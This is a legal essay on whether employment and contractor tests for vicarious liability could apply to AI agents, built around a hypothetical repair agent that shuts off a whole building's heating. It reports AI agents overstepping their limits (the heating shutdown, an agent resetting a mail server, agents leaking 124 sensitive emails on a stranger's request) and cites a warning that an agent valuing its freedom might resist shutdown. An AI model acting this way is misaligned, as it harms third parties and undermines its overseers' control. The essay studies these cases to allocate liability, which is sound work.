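# Applying Employee and Contractor Tests to AI Agents: Direction, Autonomy and Liability

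## How employee and contractor status decides who pays for harm

In American law, a company is usually liable for injuries its employees wrongfully cause, even when the company itself did nothing wrong. It is usually not liable for those caused by independent contractors, who are people or firms in business for themselves. Courts and legislatures have developed several tests to distinguish employees from contractors, and some legal scholars would extend the same reasoning to software that does a worker's job.

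A pedestrian hit by a delivery courier can sue the courier, but the courier may have no savings and little insurance, so the pedestrian will want to sue the delivery company as well. Brown (2023), in *Federal Court Dismisses Wrongful Death Action Against an Online Food Delivery Platform*, describes a case in which a pedestrian's parents sued DoorDash over a death they blamed on a driver carrying one of its orders. They conceded that the driver was an independent contractor, which ruled out the ordinary claim against the company. According to JD Supra's *DeRose for Estate of DeRose v. DoorDash, Inc*, they argued instead that app-based food delivery is so dangerous that DoorDash could not pass the responsibility to anyone else. The federal court in North Carolina rejected this argument and dismissed the case.

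When a driver's status is disputed, the two sides can read the same company's arrangements quite differently. In *Damas v Mordukhayev* (Supreme Court, Kings County, 2026), Marie Damas sued Uber, alleging that one of its drivers hit her as she crossed a Brooklyn street mid-block. She pointed out that Uber assigned the rides, calculated the fares, collected the money and decided when drivers got paid. The trial judge read the same contract as evidence of the driver's autonomy. Damas had not addressed the facts that New York courts usually weigh, including a driver's freedom to refuse rides, set his own hours and work for competitors, and Uber won without a trial.

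Aaron Young, a cyclist in Santa Monica, did better against Amazon. Cunningham-Parmeter recounts in *When Amazon Drivers Kill* that Young fell when the door of a delivery van opened into his bike lane. The driver worked for a logistics firm, NEA Delivery, and Amazon said NEA alone should pay. But NEA had no other customer, the driver wore an Amazon uniform and took calls from Amazon's dispatcher, and Amazon could order NEA to dismiss drivers. The court held in 2018 that a jury could reasonably find Amazon liable. Damas's and Young's claims both depended on how the company engaged its drivers, though neither of them had any say in that.

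### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. The most common tort is negligence, which means harming someone by breaching a duty of care owed to them. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care; a driver owes one to everybody on the road. For some products and activities, the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The manufacturer of a defective product may have to pay damages no matter how careful it was.

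Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The liable party need not be at fault, but the person who committed the wrong must be. If a courier drives carefully and hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a bus, the courier has ordinarily committed no tort, so the delivery company is not vicariously liable.

In employment, vicarious liability is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior make answer". *What's the Gig?* (Russell, 2026) explains that the doctrine requires that the person who committed the tort be an employee and have committed it within the scope of employment, meaning that the act was connected closely enough with the job. For this purpose, a worker is an employee if the hirer controls the manner and means of the work or has the right to control them, even if the hirer doesn't use that right. When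 a federal court in Rhode Island let an injured passenger's claim against Uber proceed, it considered what power Uber had over the driver, not how often Uber had used it.

All this is part of the law of agency. *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) defines an agent as a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and is subject to a degree of the principal's control. Computer scientists use the same word for a kind of software, without implying any legal relationship. The safest terms are "legal agent" for the person and "AI agent" for the software.

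### Why employers pay, and why those who hire contractors usually do not

Vicarious liability conflicts with the common intuition that people should pay only for their own wrongs. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, complained in 1881 that it ran against the "instinct of justice", as Westbrook recounts. Early English courts had mostly followed this intuition, holding a master liable only for harms he had expressly or implicitly commanded. That rule worked tolerably when masters were near their servants, but badly for railroads, whose directors never told an engineer to drive on the wrong track. From the 1850s, American courts made railroads pay for such mistakes.

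Control is the reason for employer liability most closely connected to the legal test. An employer chooses its workers, sets their schedules and can discipline them, so the prospect of paying damages gives it a motive to do these things safely. Cunningham-Parmeter suggests that Amazon could remove dangerous left turns from its drivers' routes, as UPS has done, and that Uber could remove drivers who speed. He doubts that having the employer pay for accidents would make workers careless, since few drivers know the doctrine and all of them risk being hurt themselves.

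Another reason to make the firm pay is that its business creates the risk. A firm that sends out thousands of vans on tight schedules can predict that some will hit people, and it seems fair to count those injuries among the costs of delivering parcels. The firm can also spread the cost across its customers through prices and insurance premiums, whereas an injured pedestrian would have to bear all of it.

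Finally, the employer can pay. A victim may have a good claim against a worker who owns nothing, but no lawyer will find it worth pursuing. Russell calls this the "judgment proof problem." Small contractors can pose the same problem. For example, a truck delivering Amazon packages killed a nine-month-old girl, and the firm that operated it owned two vehicles and went out of business after the accident.

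Ability to pay cannot justify the doctrine by itself, as Cunningham-Parmeter concedes, because it would make every rich company liable for everyone it dealt with. The limit on liability has to come from the other reasons, and courts have mostly used control as that limit.

Someone who hires a contractor is ordinarily not liable for harm the contractor causes, with exceptions for certain dangerous activities and for the hirer's own carelessness. A householder who hires a roofer, for example, does not know how to roof, cannot sensibly supervise the job and may well be the poorer of the two. The roofer serves many customers, owns the ladders, carries the insurance and is in the best position to prevent an accident. Making the householder pay would do little for safety and would not improve the victim's chances of compensation.

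The contractor rule fits a courier on a borrowed scooter much less well than it fits a roofer. Timothy Lytton, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal's *The National Pulse*, sees a tension in how Amazon and Uber do business. They keep prices low partly by insisting that their drivers are contractors, but they build their brands by promising the consistent service people expect from a company's own staff. If the drivers cannot pay for the harm they cause and the company directs their work, the reasons for the contractor rule mostly no longer apply, whatever the drivers' status under the contract.

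### How the doctrine still reaches firms that outsource

For much of the twentieth century, the distinction between employees and contractors hurt victims less than one might expect, because large firms used their own employees for so much of their work. Once firms began to outsource cleaning, deliveries and call centres, more of the harm fell outside respondeat superior. Some scholars predicted that liability would wither as firms fragmented. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that they were too pessimistic, because the technology that makes outsourcing easy also gives the hiring firm a great deal of control.

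Van Loo divides control into the abilities to monitor workers, instruct them as they work, and punish them. Henry Ford had to walk his factory floor with a stopwatch, but a bank can now listen in on an independent call centre's conversations, and Amazon can track a contract driver's route through an app and phone when the driver falls behind. A platform can also punish workers by shutting them out of the market it runs. Courts have begun to treat such facts as evidence of control. For a century, cruise lines were not liable for negligent doctors on their ships. A federal appeals court departed from that rule in 2014, partly because telemedicine now lets a company on shore supervise the ship's infirmary. In several suits by passengers who alleged assault by Uber drivers, judges ruled for the plaintiffs on control, relying on the company's app, its limits on refusing rides and its use of customer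 ratings.

Regulators have also pushed companies to monitor third parties. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to oversee the developers of outside apps, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told banks to police their service providers and include consequences for violations in their contracts. A company under such an order cannot easily claim that it did not know what its contractors were doing. If its audits reveal wrongdoing and it does nothing, a court may find that it ratified the conduct, meaning that it adopted it after the fact. Legislators and courts have also made some duties non-delegable, so the hirer is liable for a breach even when a contractor was doing the work, regardless of how much control the hirer had.

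Van Loo admits that the revival is piecemeal. The common-law test has more than ten factors, courts weigh them differently, and Amazon has sometimes escaped liability for its contractors' crashes despite directing their destinations, deadlines and routes. In *Damas*, decided in 2026, the plaintiff's case did not reach a jury even though the app assigned rides and set fares. Van Loo's account is therefore more convincing about what the control test permits than about how a particular court will rule.

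Making firms liable for the workers they control also gives them an incentive to control less. Some of the scholars Van Loo discusses think the present law has this effect, leading firms to use contractors for the work that most needs an employer's supervision.

### Three tests and their purposes

Respondeat superior is one of many rules that depend on who counts as an employee. Others govern minimum wages, overtime, unemployment insurance and collective bargaining, and lawmakers have not used one test for all of them. *Worker Classification* (Shimabukuro, 2021) sets out the three most important tests.

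| Test | Question it asks | Area of law it was made for | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control test (the common-law agency test) | Does the hirer control, or have the right to control, the manner and means of the work? | Tort: the hirer's liability to people whom the worker injures. Federal collective-bargaining law also uses it. | In a tort suit, the injured person. In a collective-bargaining case, whoever says the worker is a contractor. |
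| Economic-reality test | Does the worker depend on the hirer for work, or run a business of his or her own? | Federal minimum wage and overtime, under the Fair Labor Standards Act | Ordinarily the worker who claims the wages. The test presumes nothing either way. |
| ABC test | Can the hirer show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade? | State unemployment insurance and some other state employment laws | The hirer, on all three points. The test presumes employment. |

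The control test developed mainly to decide who pays when a worker injures a stranger. The other two developed mainly to help underpaid or unprotected workers, and a person can be an employee for one purpose and a contractor for the other. New York courts have come close to treating the same workers both ways. In 2020 a state appellate court held that Uber drivers were employees for unemployment insurance. When Damas relied on a similar ruling about couriers for the delivery company Postmates, the judge answered that a decision on unemployment benefits does not bind a court deciding who pays for an accident.

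In *Koussa v. Attorney Gen* (2022), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts kept two proposed measures off the ballot because they joined two separate policy decisions. The measures would have made app-based drivers contractors for pay and benefits and, in obscure wording near the end, for lawsuits by people the drivers injured. A voter might well want better pay for drivers and still want to be able to sue the company after a crash. The Department of Labor similarly limited the reach of its 2024 rule on the economic-reality test, which it said had no effect on laws that use other standards.

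A court or legislature could still use a wage test in accident cases, but it would need to justify doing so. One argument for the economic-reality test is that a worker who depends on a single hirer is less likely to have the assets to pay a victim. Courts also once treated serving many customers as a sign that a worker was independent. For the ABC test, one might argue that the hirer knows far more about its own arrangements than an injured pedestrian does, and so should have to prove them. These arguments are reasonable for people but harder to make for software, which earns no wages and has no livelihood to protect.

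### AI agents and the two practical questions

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from someone, chooses its own steps and acts on outside systems, such as email accounts, payment services or a building's heating controls. Suppose a software company (the developer) builds one, and a firm that manages blocks of flats (the deployer) uses it to handle repairs. One January evening a tenant (the user) reports a leaking radiator and asks the AI agent to deal with it. The AI agent books a plumber for the morning and shuts off the heating for the whole building to stop the leak until then. Overnight the pipes freeze and burst in the flat of a neighbour who was away and had never heard of the AI agent.

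Before that evening, the management firm had to decide the AI agent's autonomy, meaning how much it could do without a person's approval. The firm might reasonably have let the agent book a plumber on its own but required approval for anything that affected other tenants. The burst pipes raise a separate question of whether the neighbour can recover damages from the tenant, the management firm or the developer.

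The neighbour is in much the same position as the pedestrian, and several of the reasons for vicarious liability apply with some force. The AI agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court could give one. The management firm can change the agent's permissions, and the developer can change the software. But these reasons do not show which of the two companies should be liable, and it is not obvious that software can commit the tort that vicarious liability requires. The two practical questions also affect each other. If a court treated the approval step as proof of control, the management firm would have a reason to leave it out, which would not make the neighbour's pipes any safer.

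## Whether an AI agent can be treated as a worker in law

Suppose the neighbour whose pipes burst sues the management firm and argues that the AI agent was in effect its employee. The firm's lawyers can cite the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not legislation, but courts rely on it heavily. Comment e to section 1.04 states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law. The reason it gives is that programs are "at present" only "instrumentalities", or tools, of their users. Someone whose software goes wrong, however unexpectedly, is therefore in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

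Taken literally, comment e means that an AI agent cannot be a worker in law. The Restatement treats an employee as a type of legal agent, so a program that cannot be a legal agent cannot be an employee. It cannot be an independent contractor either, since it is neither a person nor a firm. The tests for classifying workers would therefore not apply, however closely the management firm controlled its AI agent.

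The neighbour could still sue the management firm for its own negligence, perhaps because it let the AI agent control the whole building's heating in January without anyone's approval, or sue the developer for supplying a defective product. Either claim might succeed, but the neighbour would have to show that the firm itself was at fault or that the software was defectively designed. If a caretaker employed by the firm had carelessly shut off the heating, the neighbour would need to prove only the caretaker's carelessness, and the firm would be liable however well it had chosen and trained him. On the literal reading, then, a firm that replaces its caretaker with software avoids this vicarious liability.

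Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents at common law, but also shows that the drafters supported it with a single article, from 2000, and cited none of the earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. Scholars still disagree. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already expects agents to use their discretion and sometimes to act against instructions. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that treating bots as agents with actual authority would create a relationship unrecognisable as one between principal and agent.

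The words "at present" suggest that the rule could change as software improves, but improvement would not remove every difficulty. Under the Restatement's definition, agency arises when two persons consent to one acting on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Getting better at booking plumbers does not make a program a person or enable it to give legal consent. The neighbour's lawyer would have to ask the court to extend the law by analogy, or ask a legislature to change it.

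### Arguments for treating an AI agent like an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, makes the most direct case for treating an AI system as the "servant" (the old legal word for an employee) of a human principal. Lior would make the principal strictly liable for the harm the system causes. Lior reads the Restatement's phrase "at present" as describing the software of 2006 and would amend the Restatement to reflect later technology.

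None of this would give AI agents rights or make them defendants. Lior compares them to judgment-proof human agents, such as a courier with no savings. In both cases, the law can usefully hold only the principal liable. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide whether and how much to use the AI agent, while a stranger can do little to avoid it.

Other scholars have compared AI systems to products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons". Lior argues that these comparisons all reduce to agency, because in each a human owner, keeper or maker pays. Lior is roughly right about who pays, but the conditions for liability differ, so an injured person could win under one rule and lose under another. A manufacturer is liable if the product was defective. In many places, a dog's owner is liable only if he had reason to know the dog was dangerous. An employer is liable if the employee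 committed a tort in the course of the job.

Lior's comparison with companies is weaker. Lior argues that agency law already covers non-human parties, because a company acts through its directors, who are agents of the shareholders, and the shareholders pay if the company cannot. But courts make shareholders pay only in exceptional cases, and Kolt notes that the Restatement's drafters denied that directors are true agents of the shareholders. A company is also a legal person with its own assets because legislatures made it one. Legislatures could do the same for software, but they have not, and Lior does not want them to.

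The analogy also leaves open who the principal is. Lior names owners, operators, designers, trainers and programmers as candidates, so both the management firm and the developer could qualify.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that a company might escape liability by having an AI program do an employee's work, because many legal rules depend on intent and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. To prevent this, they would apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. They argue that, in general, nobody should owe less care because an AI agent has replaced a human one.

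This approach helps with whether software can commit a tort, because negligence does not depend on what went on in the worker's mind. If an AI agent shut off the heating for a whole building on a freezing night because of one leaking radiator, a court could ask whether a reasonable caretaker would have done the same. If not, the court could treat the firm as though a careless caretaker had done it.

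However, Ayres and Balkin only partly follow the comparison with human workers. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they reject the analogy with a careless journalist and compare the model to a badly designed product, so the question becomes how carefully its designers trained, filtered and tested it. Their principle therefore allows vicarious liability but does not require it. A legislature could satisfy it just as well by imposing a demanding duty of care on the companies themselves.

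In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability for new technologies proposed that a business using autonomous technology in a way functionally equivalent to employing a human helper should be liable for it as it would be vicariously liable for the helper. If a hospital would be liable for a nurse who gave the wrong dose, it would be liable on the same terms for a machine that did the nurse's job. The group would judge the machine by the performance the law accepts from people until machines outperform them, and then by the performance of comparable machines. It saw no need to make the technology a legal person.

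The EU has not adopted this rule. It separately proposed the AI Liability Directive and then dropped it, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes in *AI and liability* (2026).

Equal treatment would also preserve the contractor rule, which may disappoint some supporters of equal treatment. If the AI agent replaced a caretaker on the payroll, the management firm would pay for the burst pipes. If it replaced an outside repairs company that tenants phoned at night, the firm could argue that it was never vicariously liable for that company and should not become so by switching to software. Many AI agents also do a mixture of jobs that no single worker did before. A court that accepted equal treatment would therefore still need to decide whether the job, as the deployer has arranged it, resembles an employee's or a contractor's. This is the most plausible use for the employment tests. Courts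 would use them to decide how a deployer's liability for software should compare with its liability for people, without having to find that the software is a person.

### Agency law as a guide to design and regulation

Some scholars find agency law useful without wanting courts to apply it to software. Kolt uses it to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI agents, which may have information the user lacks, exceed their authority, serve somebody else's interests or pass the work to another AI agent. Kolt does not examine whether the doctrine applies directly, but borrows from it to propose new rules. For example, the Restatement makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule avoids the difficulty in comment e because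 the fault is the company's.

Kolt is more cautious about rules that make liability depend on control, and quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could avoid liability by failing to control the programs they operate. The management firm, for example, might do this by dropping its approval step.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, write for engineers as much as lawyers. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to do both. Human agents stay within their authority partly because they fear the consequences of exceeding it. Software has to reach other systems through interfaces (APIs), which accept some requests and refuse others. For example, the heating system in the block of flats could accept the AI agent's commands for a single flat but refuse a command to shut down the building. Desai and Riedl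 also find that computer scientists' theory of agents has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they propose that developers train AI agents with that duty in mind.

They nevertheless call it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. They fear that talking about software as a person will eventually give it legal personality, which companies could use to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried a version of this defence after a customer relied on its chatbot's incorrect information about a discount, which the airline refused to honour. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

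The airline wanted the chatbot to be held responsible in its place. Lior's version of the analogy would have the opposite effect, because vicarious liability makes the company liable for what the software does. Desai and Riedl's warning is a good reason to avoid legal personality and careless language, but it is not a reason to excuse the management firm from liability. A liability rule is also needed however good the design is. A better interface might have kept the pipes from freezing, but once they have burst, somebody has to pay for the damage to the neighbour's floor.

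### Does it matter that an AI agent cannot be deterred?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues present the fullest case against the analogy in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They argue that several companies share control of an AI agent, that the agent cannot perform the duties a legal agent owes to a principal, and that it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose if held liable. They add that respondeat superior fits AI agents badly because courts define the scope of employment partly by reference to human failings, such as drunkenness and personal motives.

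A decisive objection to making the AI agent itself liable is that a fine does not deter software that does not value money. Engineers could try to make it value money, but Kolt warns that an AI agent with its own finances to protect would have conflicts of interest with its user, and that one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Employer liability does not, however, depend on the worker's fear of paying damages. A courier who owns nothing also has little to fear from a judgment, but the delivery company can respond to the threat of one. The management firm can do the same by narrowing the AI agent's permissions, adding an approval step, changing supplier or going back to a caretaker. The AI agent's lack of assets is therefore a reason to hold a company liable. Cheong and colleagues come close to accepting this. They call the intuition behind respondeat superior sound, because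 liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and object mainly to the doctrine's detailed test.

Human workers have reasons to be careful that AI agents lack. Couriers drive carefully partly because they could be hurt, dismissed or prosecuted, and their employers benefit from this caution without having to create it. The companies behind an AI agent must instead supply every safeguard through training, instructions and permissions. This makes it more important that those companies face liability, but it does not show how to divide that liability between the deployer and the developer.

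Cheong and colleagues also document serious failures by AI agents. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Others disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner made an urgent-sounding request. These failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer. But a legal agent owes loyalty, obedience and disclosure to the principal, and the neighbour's claim does not depend on any of these duties, since employers are liable for the torts of disloyal and incompetent employees too.

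The duty of care is harder to apply, because a court needs a standard for judging whether an AI agent's act was negligent. For a surgeon or a broker, the standard comes from licensing, professional bodies and decades of malpractice cases. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such profession, and that benchmarks rank models but do not establish what level of performance is acceptable. The European group's comparison with a human helper provides a standard when the AI agent does a recognisable human job, such as looking after a building's heating. The comparison is much less helpful when no person has ever done the job, such as adjusting the temperature of a thousand flats every minute in response to electricity prices.

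Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, raises a related objection about autonomy. He argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most difficult to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. This is a serious problem in contract cases, where the question is often whether the agent had power to bind the principal. It is less serious for accidents, because an employer is still liable when a driver runs a red light on a delivery, even though the employer never authorised it.

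Shared control makes it harder to say which company should pay, but it also arises with human workers. Amazon and NEA Delivery both had power over the driver whose door knocked Aaron Young off his bicycle, and the court did not conclude that this freed Amazon from liability.

### English law on vicarious liability for AI

English lawyers have reached the same result as comment e through different reasoning. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published a legal statement on AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it.

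The taskforce reasons that nobody can be vicariously liable for a wrong unless another legal person is liable for it, and an AI system is not a legal person. Whittaker (2026), who was a member of the taskforce's expert group, stresses in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce's statement sets out existing law and does not propose reforms. A judge can therefore use the statement to find what the present rule probably is, but it does not address Lior's argument that the rule ought to change.

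An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. If the management firm's building manager saw a frost warning and left the AI agent in charge of the heating anyway, the neighbour could base a claim against the firm on the manager's negligence. Vicarious liability will become less useful to claimants as AI agents take on more of the work, because fewer employees will be involved who could have been careless. If all the firm's employees were asleep when the pipes burst, the neighbour may be unable to show that any of them was negligent.

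The other routes have gaps as well. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, producers are strictly liable for defective products, but Whittaker explains that a purely software system is unlikely to count as a product under the present law, which the Law Commission plans to review. Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. Some defendants owe non-delegable duties, as hospitals do to their patients, and cannot escape them by blaming a developer. The neighbour is not the management firm's patient or employee, so the firm may not owe them such a duty. An English court could therefore accept that the AI agent did something no competent caretaker would have done and still award the neighbour nothing.

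Mandagere reports that the taskforce did liken an autonomous AI system to a child when discussing causation. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches, the child's choice to strike one does not usually excuse the adult. Similarly, a developer may remain liable for harm even though the AI agent chose the harmful step. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, reports the taskforce's view that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. English law can evidently take account of software that makes choices. The obstacle to vicarious liability is the requirement that the wrongdoer be a person. Parliament could remove that requirement for AI agents without making them persons for any other purpose.

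### The program and the company that supplies it

Comment e and the taskforce's reasoning apply only to the program. The developer is a company, which can consent to act for someone else, commit torts, own assets and buy insurance. A court can apply existing law, without analogy, to decide whether the developer was the management firm's independent contractor.

Only some suppliers of AI agents are contractors. A company that licenses software and leaves the customer to run it is more like a shop that sells tools, and its liability depends mainly on product law and its own negligence. A company that hosts the AI agent, monitors it, updates it and handles repair requests for a monthly fee is performing a service, as an outside repairs company would. The same code could be supplied under either arrangement.

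An AI agent's relationship with its deployer may resemble employment even if the agent's developer is an independent contractor. A warehouse that directs a temporary forklift driver's work may be liable for the driver's carelessness, even though the staffing agency that sent him is an independent business. Similarly, a court that accepted the analogy could hold the management firm liable for the AI agent shutting off the heating and still treat the developer as an independent contractor. If the pipes had instead frozen because the developer installed a faulty update overnight, the firm might not be vicariously liable for the developer's mistake.

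Confusing these questions could change who wins. Suppose the management firm produces a contract that calls the developer an independent contractor, and the court looks no further. The neighbour would then have to sue the developer, a company he has never dealt with, over code he cannot inspect, even though the firm chose the AI agent's permissions and could have withheld control of the heating. If the court looked only at the program, it might make the firm pay for a fault that only the developer could have found.

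## Applying the control test

A court willing to compare an AI agent with a worker would probably start with the control test, which tort law already applies to people. Section 7.07(3)(a) of the Restatement, reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), treats a legal agent as an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of that person's work.

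"Manner and means" refers to how a worker does the job, not what the job should achieve. Anyone who hires a roofer decides which roof needs mending, so control over the result is weak evidence of employment. An Oregon court explained in *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009) that an employer directs the result and also controls how the worker achieves it. A legal agent who keeps control of the details is not an employee. If the management firm tells its AI agent to get a leak repaired, it has specified a result, and if it adds that the AI agent must never turn off the heating in more than one flat, it has also specified part of the means.

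An unused right to control still counts, and the Supreme Court of California's *Ayala v. Antelope Valley Newspapers* (2014) shows how much difference this can make. Newspaper carriers wanted to sue their publisher as a group for wage protections. The trial court refused, partly because the publisher supervised them unevenly. For example, it told some carriers how to fold the papers but not others. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have asked how much control the publisher was entitled to exercise, starting with its standard contract. A hirer may see no need to use a power that it still has.

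*Ayala* explained how to recognise a right of control, though it did not decide whether the carriers were employees. A court can ask whether the worker would have to obey an instruction or face dismissal. The power to dismiss a worker without cause is "perhaps the strongest evidence" of control, because a worker who can lose the job at any moment has good reason to do as he is told. But the contract is not conclusive if the parties' conduct shows that they divided the power differently in practice.

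### The ten factors

Section 220(2) of the 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency* lists ten facts that help distinguish employees from contractors. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reprints them in full. California's courts treat most of them as secondary to the right of control. In a 1990 opinion about a newspaper carrier's road accident, available on Justia, the Arizona Supreme Court noted that none of the additional factors is decisive. The table applies all ten to an AI agent.

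| Factor in § 220(2) | What a court could examine for an AI agent | Does it work for software? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Control the hirer may exercise over the details, under the agreement | Instructions, permissions, approval steps, monitoring and the power to stop it | Yes |
| (b) Whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business | Nothing, since a program has no business of its own | Always points towards employment |
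| (c) Whether people in the area usually do such work under supervision or as unsupervised specialists | How people do the same job | Yes, if people do the job at all |
| (d) Skill required | Whether the hirer knows enough to direct or check the work | In part |
| (e) Who supplies the tools and the place of work | Who supplies the accounts, passwords, servers and connected equipment | Yes, though several companies may supply them |
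| (f) Length of the engagement | Either a deployment lasting years or a session lasting minutes | No clear meaning |
| (g) Payment by time or by the job | Nothing, since a program is not paid | No meaning |
| (h) Whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business | The hirer's business | Yes |
| (i) Whether the parties believe they are creating employment | The buyer's belief, which is that it has bought software | Always points away from employment |
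| (j) Whether the hirer is in business | The hirer's own status | Yes |

The factors that can be applied to software mostly describe the job or the hirer. Arranging repairs is part of a property manager's regular business whether a caretaker or a program does it, so factor (h) points towards employment in the burst-pipes case. It would point away from employment for a tenant who once used an AI agent to plan a holiday. Factor (c) supports the neighbour's case if property managers usually supervise their caretakers, but supports the firm's if they usually leave heating systems to outside engineers.

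Skill is a less reliable sign of independence in software than in people. Courts treat a skilled worker as more independent because an unskilled hirer can seldom tell him how to do the job. An AI agent may have far more expertise in boilers than anyone at the management firm and still follow detailed orders from whoever writes its instructions. Skill still matters somewhat where the firm could not have recognised a dangerous plan even if it had seen one.

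The factors that fail concern the worker's own economic life. An AI agent has no trade and no pay, and nobody who buys one believes he is hiring an employee. Factors (b) and (i) each give the same answer for every AI agent, and the two answers point in opposite directions, so neither helps a court decide. The payment factor can also mislead. If the developer charges the management firm a fee for each repair request, that looks like payment by the job, which suggests a contractor. But the developer gets the money, so the fee is evidence of the developer's status, not the program's. All ten factors keep their ordinary meaning when the question is whether the developer, as a company, is the firm's contractor.

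### Instructions, permissions and the power to stop

Most of the useful evidence therefore falls under factor (a), and much of it will be in the AI agent's settings. In a June 2026 overview of American law on AI agents, the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests asking what permissions, passwords, instructions and system access a company gave the software. It also advises companies to document the limits on the software's authority and when a person must approve its actions.

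A system prompt contains standing instructions that the deployer writes and the AI agent receives with each user's request. It is the closest thing to an employer's rulebook. Prompts vary in how much they specify about how the work is done. A deployer might instruct the agent only to resolve repairs quickly and politely, or might specify which plumber to call, how long to wait and when to leave the boiler alone. Even the vaguer prompt is evidence of a right to control, because the deployer could have written the more detailed one.

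A caretaker who ignores an order is still an employee, because he was bound to obey it. An employer therefore could not cite a worker's disobedience to show that it had no real control, as a deployer might when an AI agent fails to follow its prompt.

Tool permissions determine which outside systems the AI agent can reach and what it can do there. They resemble the keys an employer gives a caretaker, but can be much more specific. For example, the management firm could let the AI agent read the boiler's temperature without letting it change the setting. Permissions are stronger evidence of control than prompts because they restrict the AI agent whether or not it follows instructions. They also show how the firm divided the work between the software and its own staff.

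With an approval step, the AI agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it, which is the clearest form of control over means. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for approval before certain operations. If the management firm's building manager had to approve any change to the heating and clicked "yes" without reading, the firm had control and used it badly. The neighbour would then have little need for the comparison with employment, because he could sue over the manager's own carelessness.

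Monitoring is more ambiguous. A firm that reads a weekly summary of completed repairs is checking results, as a householder does with a roofer, but a firm that watches each step as it happens and can interrupt is supervising the means. The same log could serve either purpose, so a court would need to know who could see it, how soon, and what they could do in response.

The power to stop the AI agent corresponds to the power to dismiss, which *Ayala* treated as strong evidence of employment. Nearly every deployer can switch its AI agent off at any time without giving a reason, so on this evidence nearly every AI agent would be an employee. A developer that hosts the AI agent can usually switch it off too, so the power to stop it does not show whose employee it would be. It would be more informative to ask whether anyone could have stopped the particular act. A person has a real chance to interrupt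 a boiler shutdown that takes effect in an hour, and almost none to interrupt one that takes effect in a second. But courts have not required that employers of people have such a chance. Railroads in the 1850s had to pay for harm caused by engineers whom no director could have reached in time.

The choice between the right to control and its exercise is unusually important for AI agents. An AI agent by definition chooses its own steps, so a court that looked only at the control a hirer actually exercised would find that most AI agents resembled contractors. Nearly all of them would resemble employees if the court looked at the right to control, because someone can always rewrite the prompt or narrow the permissions. The ten factors would then mostly confirm a result the court had already reached by choosing a version of the test.

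### Control through an app

Courts have some experience with control through software, because Uber, Lyft and Amazon direct much of their drivers' work through apps. Cunningham-Parmeter has studied the resulting cases, most of which are about pay and benefits. In *O'Connor v. Uber* (2015), Uber told a federal court in California that it was a technology company that supplied drivers with leads. The court called this "semantic framing". It noted that Uber set drivers' pay, forbade them to find passengers outside the app and threatened to drop those with poor customer ratings. It concluded that Uber had a great deal of control over the manner and means of the drivers' work.

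No human supervisor has to give an order in such a system. In *Razak v. Uber* (2020), a federal appeals court described limousine drivers in Pennsylvania who had 15 seconds to respond to a ride request. They could decline, but Uber moved them offline if they declined too many, and it did not reveal the destination until they had accepted. But the drivers could also run personal errands while online, choose how much to work, and drive for Lyft. The court held that the evidence conflicted and refused to rule that the drivers were contractors. By contrast, a Florida court held in *McGillis* (2017) that Uber drivers were not employees for unemployment benefits purposes.

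Lyft's drivers raised much the same difficulty. In *Cotter v. Lyft* (2015), Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, left the drivers' status to a jury and complained that the jurors would have to fit a square peg into one of two round holes.

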